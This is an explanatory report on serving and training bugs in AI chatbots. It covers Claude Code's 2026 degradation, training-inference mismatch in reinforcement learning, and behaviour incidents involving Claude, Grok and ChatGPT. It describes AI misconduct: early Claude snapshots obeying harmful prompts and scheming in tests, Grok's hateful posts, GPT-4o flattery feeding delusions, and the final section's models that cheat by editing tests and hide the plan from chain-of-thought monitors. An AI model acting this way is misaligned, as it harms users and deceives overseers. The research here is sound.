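Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately serving worse answers to save money. They had some reason to be wary. *Anthropic status* (2025), another post on Willison's blog, notes that the company had previously reported a serving bug that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Anthropic denied the accusation and said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check this directly, but a compiler bug that drops the best token doesn't save money. Still, there is some truth in the suspicion, because the pressure to serve answers cheaply seems to have led engineers to the code that failed, without anyone choosing to make answers worse. Approximate search is used to save time, and timkellogg.me attributes the wrong TPU setting to a performance optimisation.

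### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In Claude Code, a model works on a software project over many steps by reading files, running commands and editing code. Complaints about its quality grew during March 2026, and on April 23 Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The report attributes the problems to three causes, all in the product's own software and settings. It says the weights and the inference engine were fine, and developers who called the models directly through the API (the interface for other companies' software) were unaffected.

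The earliest change was a deliberate decision, not a bug. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort, which sets how long the model reasons before acting, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7 and, in a post, called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff". In the same post, it said that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the models themselves, but the company had knowingly accepted somewhat worse results from the product.

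Anthropic introduced the bug on March 26 in a change meant to reduce the computation needed to resume an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's written reasoning in the conversation history, so the model has a record at later turns of why it made an edit. Anthropic also stores the processed form of a conversation temporarily in a cache, so that each new request only requires processing the new text. If the user stays away too long, the cache discards the conversation, and the next message requires processing all of it again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave an extreme example, repeated in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, of a user who returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and could use up a significant part of their usage allowance on one message.

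The engineers' solution was meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, and then keep the full history again. Instead, the code deleted old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, because each request included an instruction to keep only the latest block. If the user sent a message during a tool call, the model lost even its reasoning about the current task. It kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

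The deletions also changed the conversation history each time, so it no longer matched the cached version and the system had to process the conversation again. The change was meant to save computing but used more of it in the affected sessions. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, which testers seldom create. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One of them, a change in how the program displays reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public version missed it. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10.

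Afterwards, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it's a single case, the investigators already knew there was a bug, and the post gives no false alarm rate. Anthropic also didn't release Opus 4.7 until April 16, six days after the fix.

The last of the three changes came with that release. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, the company removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April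 20. A likely reason for the drop is that the model partly uses the text between tool calls to work things out, and Anthropic itself says that wordiness makes Opus 4.7 "smarter on hard problems". The instruction reached the model as intended, so it was a bad design choice by the definition used here, though its effect on programming was an accident.

Outside estimates of the damage vary widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines defects, security problems and completed tasks, so it isn't comparable with 3% on one evaluation. Another security firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1, which is little evidence of a sudden decline.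 The most detailed outside work is Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, the audit found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it to changing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Either reduced effort or missing reasoning could produce that pattern.

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. Its representatives had first attributed the complaints to deliberate improvements listed in its public changelog, and some customers said they felt "gaslit". Others suspected a shortage of computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it maintained that the faults had specific technical causes. One commenter on Hacker News thought the company had pruned idle sessions to cut costs and used waiting time as an excuse. The two motives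 are hard to separate because reprocessing a long conversation is both slow and expensive, and the bug would have been the same either way.

A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ raised a problem that probably matters more for accidental harm. People watching a model work can see the quality drop and correct it, but in an automated chain of tasks, nobody may notice until several tasks later, when other work already depends on the faulty result.

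### ChatGPT's nonsense of February 2024

The worse a serving bug makes the text, the sooner somebody is likely to find it. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense, and users posted screenshots. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that an optimisation had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The company's kernels, small programs that run on the chips, gave wrong results on certain GPU configurations. Seven minutes after announcing an investigation, OpenAI announced that it had identified the problem. Its status page shows normal service about seven and a half hours later, while Gizmodo gives a recovery time about nine hours after that. By either account, the problem lasted less than a day, whereas the subtler faults in Claude lasted for weeks.

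### How a serving fault gets into training

None of these incidents is known to have altered a model's weights, but serving faults could do so during reinforcement learning, when the model has to generate an enormous number of answers. Trainers, the programs that calculate changes to the weights, generate text slowly, so developers generate the answers with an inference engine of the kind that serves users, such as vLLM or SGLang. The trainer then calculates the update from these answers and their rewards, so if the engine picks the wrong tokens, the model is trained on the wrong data.

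Even without an obvious bug, the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities, although they load the same weights. Researchers call this the training-inference mismatch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to differences in low-level code, the order of additions and numerical precision.

The order of additions matters because computers round. Many models use a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore rounds back to 1, and so does adding another 0.003. But if the two small numbers are added first, 1 plus 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078. Without rounding, both orders would give 1.006. A model performs billions of additions, and its trainer and its inference engine group them differently because each is built for speed at a different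 job.

The effect is usually tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) examines one sentence that the model Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition math problem. The engine and the trainer nearly agree on most of its words, but after "The problem states", the engine wrote "that", while the trainer's first choice was a colon and a new line.

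Such disagreements are worse in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router picks the few experts with the highest scores, so a rounding difference can send the same token through different experts in the two programs. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the main source of instability in training such models. It proposes recording which experts the engine used and having the trainer reuse them.

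The training method assumes that the answers come from the policy itself, and the software breaks that assumption. This mismatch is a silent bug if the engineers are unaware of it, but a compromise if they accept it for speed.

### Why a small mismatch can ruin a run

Let $p_v$ be the trainer's probability for token $v$ at some point in an answer, and $q_v$ the engine's. Reinforcement learning makes a sampled token more likely if the answer did better than average and less likely if it did worse. The direction that makes token $v$ more likely is the gradient $\nabla \log p_v$. If every possible next token leads to equally good answers, there is nothing to learn at that point, and when the tokens really come from $p$ the average push is zero:

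$$\sum_v p_v \nabla \log p_v = \sum_v \nabla p_v = \nabla 1 = 0$$

When the tokens come from $q$, the pushes no longer cancel:

$$\sum_v q_v \nabla \log p_v = -\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, and the trainer gives them equal probability but the engine draws the first 52% of the time. The push on the difference between their scores is $0.52 \times 0.5 - 0.48 \times 0.5 = 0.02$, even though the tokens are equally good. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this the drift. The drift pulls the trainer's probabilities towards the engine's where an answer is going well and pushes them away after a mistake. The policy therefore learns from the engine's rounding errors as well as from the task.

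*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* measured the effect of the mismatch by removing it. The paper introduced VeXact, an engine that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical training. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters was trained on mathematics and tested on competition problems. With vLLM, it improved at first but began to decline after step 280, and its test score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534. Since only the engine differed, this is good evidence that the mismatch alone can make training collapse, at least in mathematics, where nearly all the experiments in this area have taken place.

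The same paper looked at individual updates to a smaller model, each of which should have made tokens from good answers more likely and tokens from bad answers less likely. Over the first ten steps, the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), the report on a model that converts several kinds of input into tokens, describes how training can also collapse because of a severe mismatch on one or a few tokens in an answer. The engine might give such a token a probability above 0.4 when the trainer gives it 0.01, while the two differ by only about 0.001 on the other tokens. As with the wrong TPU setting that affected Claude's users, text that the model would hardly ever write gets into the output, but here it also gets into the training data. The developers responded by strictly filtering out the affected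 answers.

Ordinary tests of the finished model may not show a problem with the number format. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model in BF16 and in FP16, a format of the same size that represents numbers eight times more finely. The model scored nearly the same in both formats on one set of competition problems, with 50.4% in BF16 and 50.6% in FP16.

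The researchers tested training on 1,460 problems that the model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should have brought it close to 100%. In BF16, a standard method peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before performance collapsed. With FP16 in both trainer and engine, accuracy reached 99%. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) had described a similar problem a few months earlier in the training of a large Chinese model, where a precision mismatch kept the reward from rising until the engineers raised the precision of the model's output layer.

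Qi and colleagues also point out that the mismatch still affects the model after training. Training adjusts the weights to suit the training program's arithmetic, but the inference engine generates the text users receive. One method of correcting for the mismatch kept training stable in BF16, but the model scored 34% on a competition test, compared with 39% for the model trained in FP16. They attribute the difference to the mismatch between the two programs.

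### Faults in passing weights and probabilities

Besides rounding, outdated weights can make the engine differ from the trainer. The engine needs new copies of the weights as training proceeds, but many systems let it keep using an old copy to avoid waiting. Li and colleagues compared the two problems in a small model trained for 40 steps on number puzzles. The model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles before training and 46.5% afterward when the trainer and engine matched. Without any correction, storing the engine's numbers in 8 bits lowered the final score to 26.4%. Keeping the original weights in the engine for all 40 steps lowered it to 0.2%, far below the score before training. Software that failed to deliver new weights would create the same condition by accident.

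Old weights do so much damage because the error compounds. Each update moves the policy further from the engine's old copy, which biases the next update and widens the gap again, whereas the number format adds a roughly constant error. A method called score centring, which subtracts the engine's average push at each point, brought the 8-bit run all the way back to 46.5% but reached only 12.2% with old weights, so a fix for one cause may not save a run damaged by the other.

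A more general correction multiplies each token's update by $p/q$, so that tokens the engine draws too often count for less. The correction is exact on average, but the multiplier can be enormous when the engine gives a token a very low probability and the trainer does not. Yu and colleagues measured the disagreements between engine and trainer in a trained mixture-of-experts model and found that the correction raised the theoretical limit on the error to more than twenty times its uncorrected value. Developers therefore cap the multiplier, which brings back some of the bias.

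The correction also requires the right $q$. By default, according to its documentation, vLLM reports probabilities from the model's raw output, before adjustments such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the choice between tokens. Suppose the raw probabilities of two tokens are 0.6 and 0.4, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 0.69 and 0.31. vLLM would choose a token using the sharpened probabilities but report the raw ones. A trainer that also computes 0.6 and 0.4 would find no mismatch and correct nothing. Because the default is documented, the bug would be the fault of whoever connected the two programs.

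These faults can escape the check that practitioners use for broken runs, the size of the KL divergence. In one of the experiments with VeXact and vLLM, the trainer calculated the policy's earlier probabilities itself instead of taking them from the engine. During roughly the first 650 steps with vLLM, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40, but the divergence stayed nearly flat because it compared two sets of probabilities that both came from the trainer. Comparing the trainer directly with the engine is more revealing, since Qi and colleagues found that the difference between them grew before every collapse. For outputs that change after a speed-up, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to failed training runs, similarly recommends comparing the faster engine with one running in BF16 and looking for tokens that have gone to different experts.

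Developers can remove the numerical mismatch between training and serving at its source if they accept slower training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers checked every operation in both programs until the results agreed exactly. Their small model reached a higher reward in fewer steps, but the run was 2.4 times slower. They also kept separate copies of the model's code for training and serving, and they warn that any slight change to either would bring the mismatch back.

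## Which other errors changed how a chatbot treats people, and were they bugs?

The serving bugs in Claude and ChatGPT mostly made answers worse without changing how the models treated people. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, developers disclosed four cases in which a chatbot's conduct did change. Test versions of Claude complied with criminal requests, xAI's Grok praised Hitler, ChatGPT flattered its users, and later versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. A bug contributed to Claude's behaviour and, if xAI described the fault accurately, caused Grok's. In both ChatGPT cases, the software seems to have worked as its engineers intended, but with results they hadn't foreseen.

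### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training

Companies that build products on Claude write their own system prompts, and some of those prompts may ask for something harmful. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing from May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had "mistakenly omitted" the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. (Fine-tuning is the further training that follows pretraining.)

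The model ordinarily had a strong aversion to harmful uses, but early snapshots often followed harmful system prompts, even in extreme cases. One prompt cast the model as a shopping assistant for illegal online markets. When the user asked for weapons-grade nuclear material, the model searched for it and recommended a seller. Anthropic also told early snapshots to run a medical advice app and help sell sham products, and they complied almost every time.

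Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined one early snapshot and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so often. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic thinks that excessive obedience to system prompts largely but not entirely explains the result.

It isn't clear how much of this the missing data caused, and Anthropic doesn't consider it the sole cause. The company restored the dataset and made several other changes to its fine-tuning, after which the model was about as cautious as earlier versions of Claude. To measure the dataset's effect, engineers would have to train a version with only the dataset restored, and the system card contains no such comparison.

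The omission was a bug, because the engineers meant to include the data in training. Anthropic doesn't say whether a script dropped the files or a person left them off a list. The bug was silent, and Anthropic found it only while investigating the model's obedience. That was before release, so it's unlikely that anyone was harmed. If the bug had gone unnoticed, the people at risk would have included the customers of any business that gave Claude a dishonest system prompt.

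Anthropic also had the opposite problem of including data it would have done better to leave out. The pretraining data contained about 150,000 published transcripts from its own research on a fictional deceptive AI, without the system prompts that explained the fiction. An early checkpoint sometimes behaved as if the story were true. In one exchange that used a format from the research, a user asked the model how it was, and the model reminded itself to put the interests of a fictional chicken company first. Anthropic mostly removed this behavior with a small corrective dataset, and it now adds machine-readable markers to such transcripts so that developers can filter them out. This was a bug only if the engineers had meant to exclude the transcripts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they had.

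### Grok's sixteen hours

Users of the social network X can summon Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, by typing @grok in a post. Software combines Grok's instructions with the posts in the thread, and the model replies publicly. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and mocked people with Jewish surnames. It also described raping one X user and gave advice on breaking into that user's home. Members of Congress collected these posts in a letter to Musk, published in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2025).

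A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces xAI's explanation in full. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code "upstream" of the bot unintentionally added old instructions, no longer supposed to be in use, to the model's input. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

xAI's engineers ran experiments, which included removing parts of the text, to find out which of the old instructions had caused the damage. They blamed three. One was to tell it like it is and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The other two were to reflect the tone of the post and to reply "just like a human". With these instructions, the model tended to match whatever thread it joined. A hostile thread drew a hostile reply, which presumably became part of the context for the next one. xAI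 deleted the old instructions, restructured the software and tested it on simulations of the threads that had triggered the behavior.

Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told lawmakers in an August letter that the incident was "a bug, plain and simple". Lim added that nobody had altered the model's weights or training data, according to Jewish Insider, which obtained the letter. If that is right, the case fits the definition well, because the software gave the model a prompt the engineers hadn't intended.

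The difficulty is that xAI had also changed Grok's instructions on purpose, two days before the outburst. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the published prompt now told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The claims had to be well substantiated, Fortune (2025) notes. Another new line, which Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes, told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, a summary of the newspaper's tests, dates this edit and two later ones. Together with xAI's own times, they give this sequence:

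| Date in July 2025 | Change to Grok on X | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | New prompt permits "politically incorrect" claims | Yes |
| 7, about 11 p.m. | Code update adds the old instructions | No, according to xAI |
| 8, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches the bot off | Yes |
| 11 | New prompt tells Grok to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly | Yes |
| 15 | xAI brings back a prompt that permits "politically incorrect" answers | Yes |

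The Decoder attributes the praise of Hitler to the deliberate edit, while xAI attributes it to the old instructions. The timing somewhat supports xAI's explanation. The deliberate edit had been live since Sunday, but the posts praising Hitler came on Tuesday, after Monday night's update. The permission to be politically incorrect also returned on July 15, and The Decoder mentions no similar posts after that. But by then xAI had restructured the software and, according to a post from Grok's account, had started to block hate speech before publication.

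The old and new instructions may both have contributed. If the engineers removed the old lines from a prompt that still contained the new permission, those lines would look decisive even if they caused harm only when combined with it. xAI gave no figures from these experiments, so outsiders can't rule this out.

Grok told users that "Elon's recent tweaks" had weakened its filters, and lawmakers raised this with Musk. The claim is poor evidence, because a model has no direct record of changes to the software around it. It may have come from X, where Musk had announced on July 4 that xAI had "improved" Grok significantly.

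Deleting the faulty instructions didn't end the effects. Within about a week, xAI had to correct its newest model, Grok 4, which sometimes answered "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. Willison (2025), in *xAI*, quotes the company's explanation that Grok has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme. The serving bug's output was now on the web, where a later model could find it.

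The posts are direct evidence of harm in this case, since they were public insults and sexual threats against identifiable people. The lawmakers wrote on July 11 that countless such posts were still online. They didn't allege that anyone had acted on the advice about breaking in.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattery, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about another day,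 so the flattery lasted four or five days.

OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Others involved fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

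Changes that pass tests individually can still cause a failure when combined. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can reply candidly or with praise. The existing reward scores the candid reply 3 points higher, while two new signals each favour praise by 2 points. With either new signal alone, the candid reply still wins by 1 point, but with both, praise wins by 1 point.

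In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developer Simon Willison calls the episode "an AI personality bug" and likens OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of an outage. By the stricter definition, it wasn't a bug. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the code computed the wrong reward. The engineers chose the signals and their weights, and the model learned the behaviour those signals rewarded.

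One argument for Willison's label is that the reward conflicted with a written intention. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But that intention was about the model's behavior rather than what the software should compute.

OpenAI chose to release the new version, just as Anthropic chose to lower the default effort in Claude Code. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at this stage, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It relied on the results and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

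Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which draws on New York Times reporting, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it because users in the trial came back more often. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI knew about the flaw when it released the update, though perhaps not how severe it would be.

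### Did the flattery harm anyone?

A flattering model can endanger someone who is losing touch with reality by agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the April update as endorsing harmful and delusional statements. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had worsened a crisis for one in a million of them, that would be 500 people.

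The most detailed individual case comes from a lawsuit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain pi in May 2025. According to the complaint, ChatGPT persuaded Brooks over the next few weeks that they had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory that could break standard encryption. Brooks spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT replied that the discovery was real. The delusion ended when Brooks described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

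These are one side's allegations, though the complaint reproduces several of ChatGPT's messages with dates, all of them after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Brooks's lawyers say the "purported rollback" didn't help. The simplest explanation is that the earlier version was already too agreeable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Brooks's case is therefore better evidence that an agreeable chatbot can harm people than that the update did so during its four or five days in April.

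Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their complaints as coordinated but separate. The states argue that ChatGPT was engineered to be agreeable and reinforces users' delusions, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading" protections for younger users. The states treat agreeableness as a lasting feature of the product, which would make the April update one instance of a longer pattern.

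### ChatGPT's goblins

The last case is sillier, but OpenAI investigated it more thoroughly than the others. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

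The habit didn't look alarming until March 2026, when GPT-5.4 made it worse. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to Nerdy, one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

Nerdy's system prompt called for playful language, which partly explained this. To check whether training had also contributed, staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

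OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. During training, however, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it, starting from a much lower level. Developers also reuse a model's own answers as examples for later training. Once some of those answers contained goblins, the next round of training taught the model to mention them more often.

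The loop carried the habit into another model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI eventually added an instruction to Codex telling GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. By then the habit had lasted at least five months and had continued after the Nerdy personality was retired.

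None of this required a bug. The reward was supposed to favour a playful style, and creature metaphors are playful, so it also favoured them without the designers knowing. The code restricted the reward to Nerdy as intended, but the metaphors spread to other settings because of how the model generalised. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with "model bugs" that show up as a sudden drop in a test score.

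The spread of the word "goblin" harmed nobody, but other traits, such as a slight tendency to agree with users, could spread the same way from one personality to the rest of a product. That tendency would be harder to notice than a rare word anyone can count, because there would be no single word to search for.

### Is "bug" an excuse?

Calling something a bug implies that nobody chose it, which can hide a decision. Of the three companies, only xAI relied on the word in its defence. It had a commercial reason to say the fault lay outside the model. Days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract to use a version of Grok, and a group of House Democrats asked what safeguards would prevent a similar incident there. If the fault lay only in the bot's connection to X, as Lim wrote, it would not affect other customers.

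Even if xAI's account is entirely true and a bug restored those lines, the account doesn't explain the decision to write them. Somebody had written them because they wanted a bot that wasn't afraid to offend. The Decoder reports that in May 2025 a staff member added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt without permission. That change was intentional, so it wasn't a bug, but it wasn't company policy either.

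Plaintiffs, by contrast, have a motive to blame deliberate design, because a company is presumably easier to hold liable for that than for an accident. Brooks's lawyers say that what happened was "not a glitch" but the result of such design. They are right that OpenAI chose its reward signals and chose to release the update, but OpenAI's published account of the update doesn't support their claim that the company knew its product would cause psychosis in some users.

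When a company publishes its code and instructions with dates, outsiders can check its explanation of an error, which is the best reply to suspicion about the word "bug". New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder. By July 11, its answers to more than half of them had moved to the right. The reporters could show that xAI's edits had caused the shift because the old prompts were available to run again.

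The same kind of check doesn't confirm xAI's account of the bug. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) notes that the old line about offending people doesn't appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI's account could still be true, because the engineers may have stopped using the line before the company began publishing prompts, or kept it in a separate file. But outsiders can't confirm when the line was in use or that anyone had retired it. xAI published its prompts by hand, and Willison recommended a system that would publish each new one automatically.

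A researcher with access to the same model could still test part of the explanation by replaying the original threads under the July 6 prompt, with and without the old instructions. xAI printed those instructions in its statement. The result would be approximate because the code that assembled the threads isn't public, but it might show whether the deliberate edit was enough by itself to cause the behavior.

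Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that xAI regularly published Grok's system prompts, while OpenAI, Google and Meta published none for their most advanced systems, which left outsiders less to check. However, the code of OpenAI's Codex tool is public, and in April 2026 it included the system prompt for GPT-5.5. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the prompt's instruction against mentioning goblins, which appeared twice, became public through this code before OpenAI had explained it.

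Publishing prompts wouldn't help with errors in training. Outsiders can't inspect the reward signals behind the GPT-4o update or the list of datasets that went into Claude Opus 4. Apollo's tests confirm that an early snapshot of Claude behaved badly, but not why. Anthropic's explanation is still easier to believe than xAI's, because Anthropic volunteered a mistake that no customer had seen and had no public failure to excuse.

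Test records could settle part of the argument about Grok. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) asked xAI whether its evaluations before the May 14 and July 4 updates had shown any signs of antisemitism and, if so, why it had released those updates. Lim, replying to the other group of lawmakers, wrote that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update. Dated results for the July 7 update would show whether xAI had evaluated it before release.

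## How did developers come to train on reasoning they meant to leave alone?

When a model does something alarming, investigators often look for an explanation in its chain of thought. Claude Mythos 5, for example, went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic found that the model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A chain of thought is useful in this way only if training hasn't taught the model which thoughts to leave out. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both intended to exclude the chain of thought from the reward, but discovered that their software had included it.

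### What a penalty on reasoning teaches

Reinforcement learning usually scores only the result of a model's work, so it reinforces the reasoning only because that reasoning came before a good result. Because the model first learned from human writing, the reasoning that helps it most is usually in ordinary language. The model often writes out its plan there, even when the plan is to cheat.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) measured how much reading a model's chain of thought helps to catch cheating. OpenAI was training its most advanced model on programming tasks, and the model had found two ways to pass without solving them. It could quit the program before all the tests ran, or raise an error that made the software skip them. The researchers had an older model, GPT-4o, look for cheating. GPT-4o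 caught 60% of these cases when it saw only the model's actions and final output, and 95% when it also saw the chain of thought.

The researchers tried putting such a monitor into the reward for a less advanced model, so that the model lost points for planning to cheat. They gave it programming projects with failing tests and told it not to edit the tests, though the software allowed it to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once they undid the edits. Without the monitor in the reward, the model cheated more and more but was open about it in its reasoning. Halfway through training, GPT-4o could catch nearly every case from that reasoning alone.

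The researchers then rewarded a model only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. This model cheated less and wrote more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the model discussed sensible fixes and which files to check in its reasoning, then rewrote a test to make it pass.

An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose that honest attempts at a hard task pass the tests 20% of the time and cheating always passes. If the reward includes the monitor's penalty, cheating that the model mentions earns 0, an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, and cheating that it doesn't mention earns 1. The model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating without writing down its plan, and the second option earns five times the reward on average. Baker and colleagues found that the penalty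 was purely beneficial early in training, perhaps because the model hadn't yet produced many unmentioned cheats for the reward to reinforce.

Concealment was fairly easy in the experiment because the monitor in the reward saw only the reasoning, and the cheating was simple enough to need no written plan. The researchers expect complicated cheating to be harder without written reasoning, though they also expect models to get better at it. They advise developers to leave the reasoning unscored and accept a somewhat weaker or more expensive model as a result, a tradeoff they call a "monitorability tax".

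The accidental cases involved graders, which are language models that score a record of the work. A grader that is supposed to judge a report might mark it down after reading "I can't find this figure, so I'll estimate it" in the reasoning. The model would then score higher by not writing that sentence. Training can remove a habit this way without the model trying to deceive anyone or change its reasoning. OpenAI is reassured that frontier models have trouble reshaping their reasoning on purpose, but that doesn't rule out this effect.

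### How Anthropic exposed Claude's reasoning

The earliest case was discovered because outsiders asked about it. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, began reviewing Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the model had never received a negative reward for reasoning about deception, cheating or similar behaviour. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

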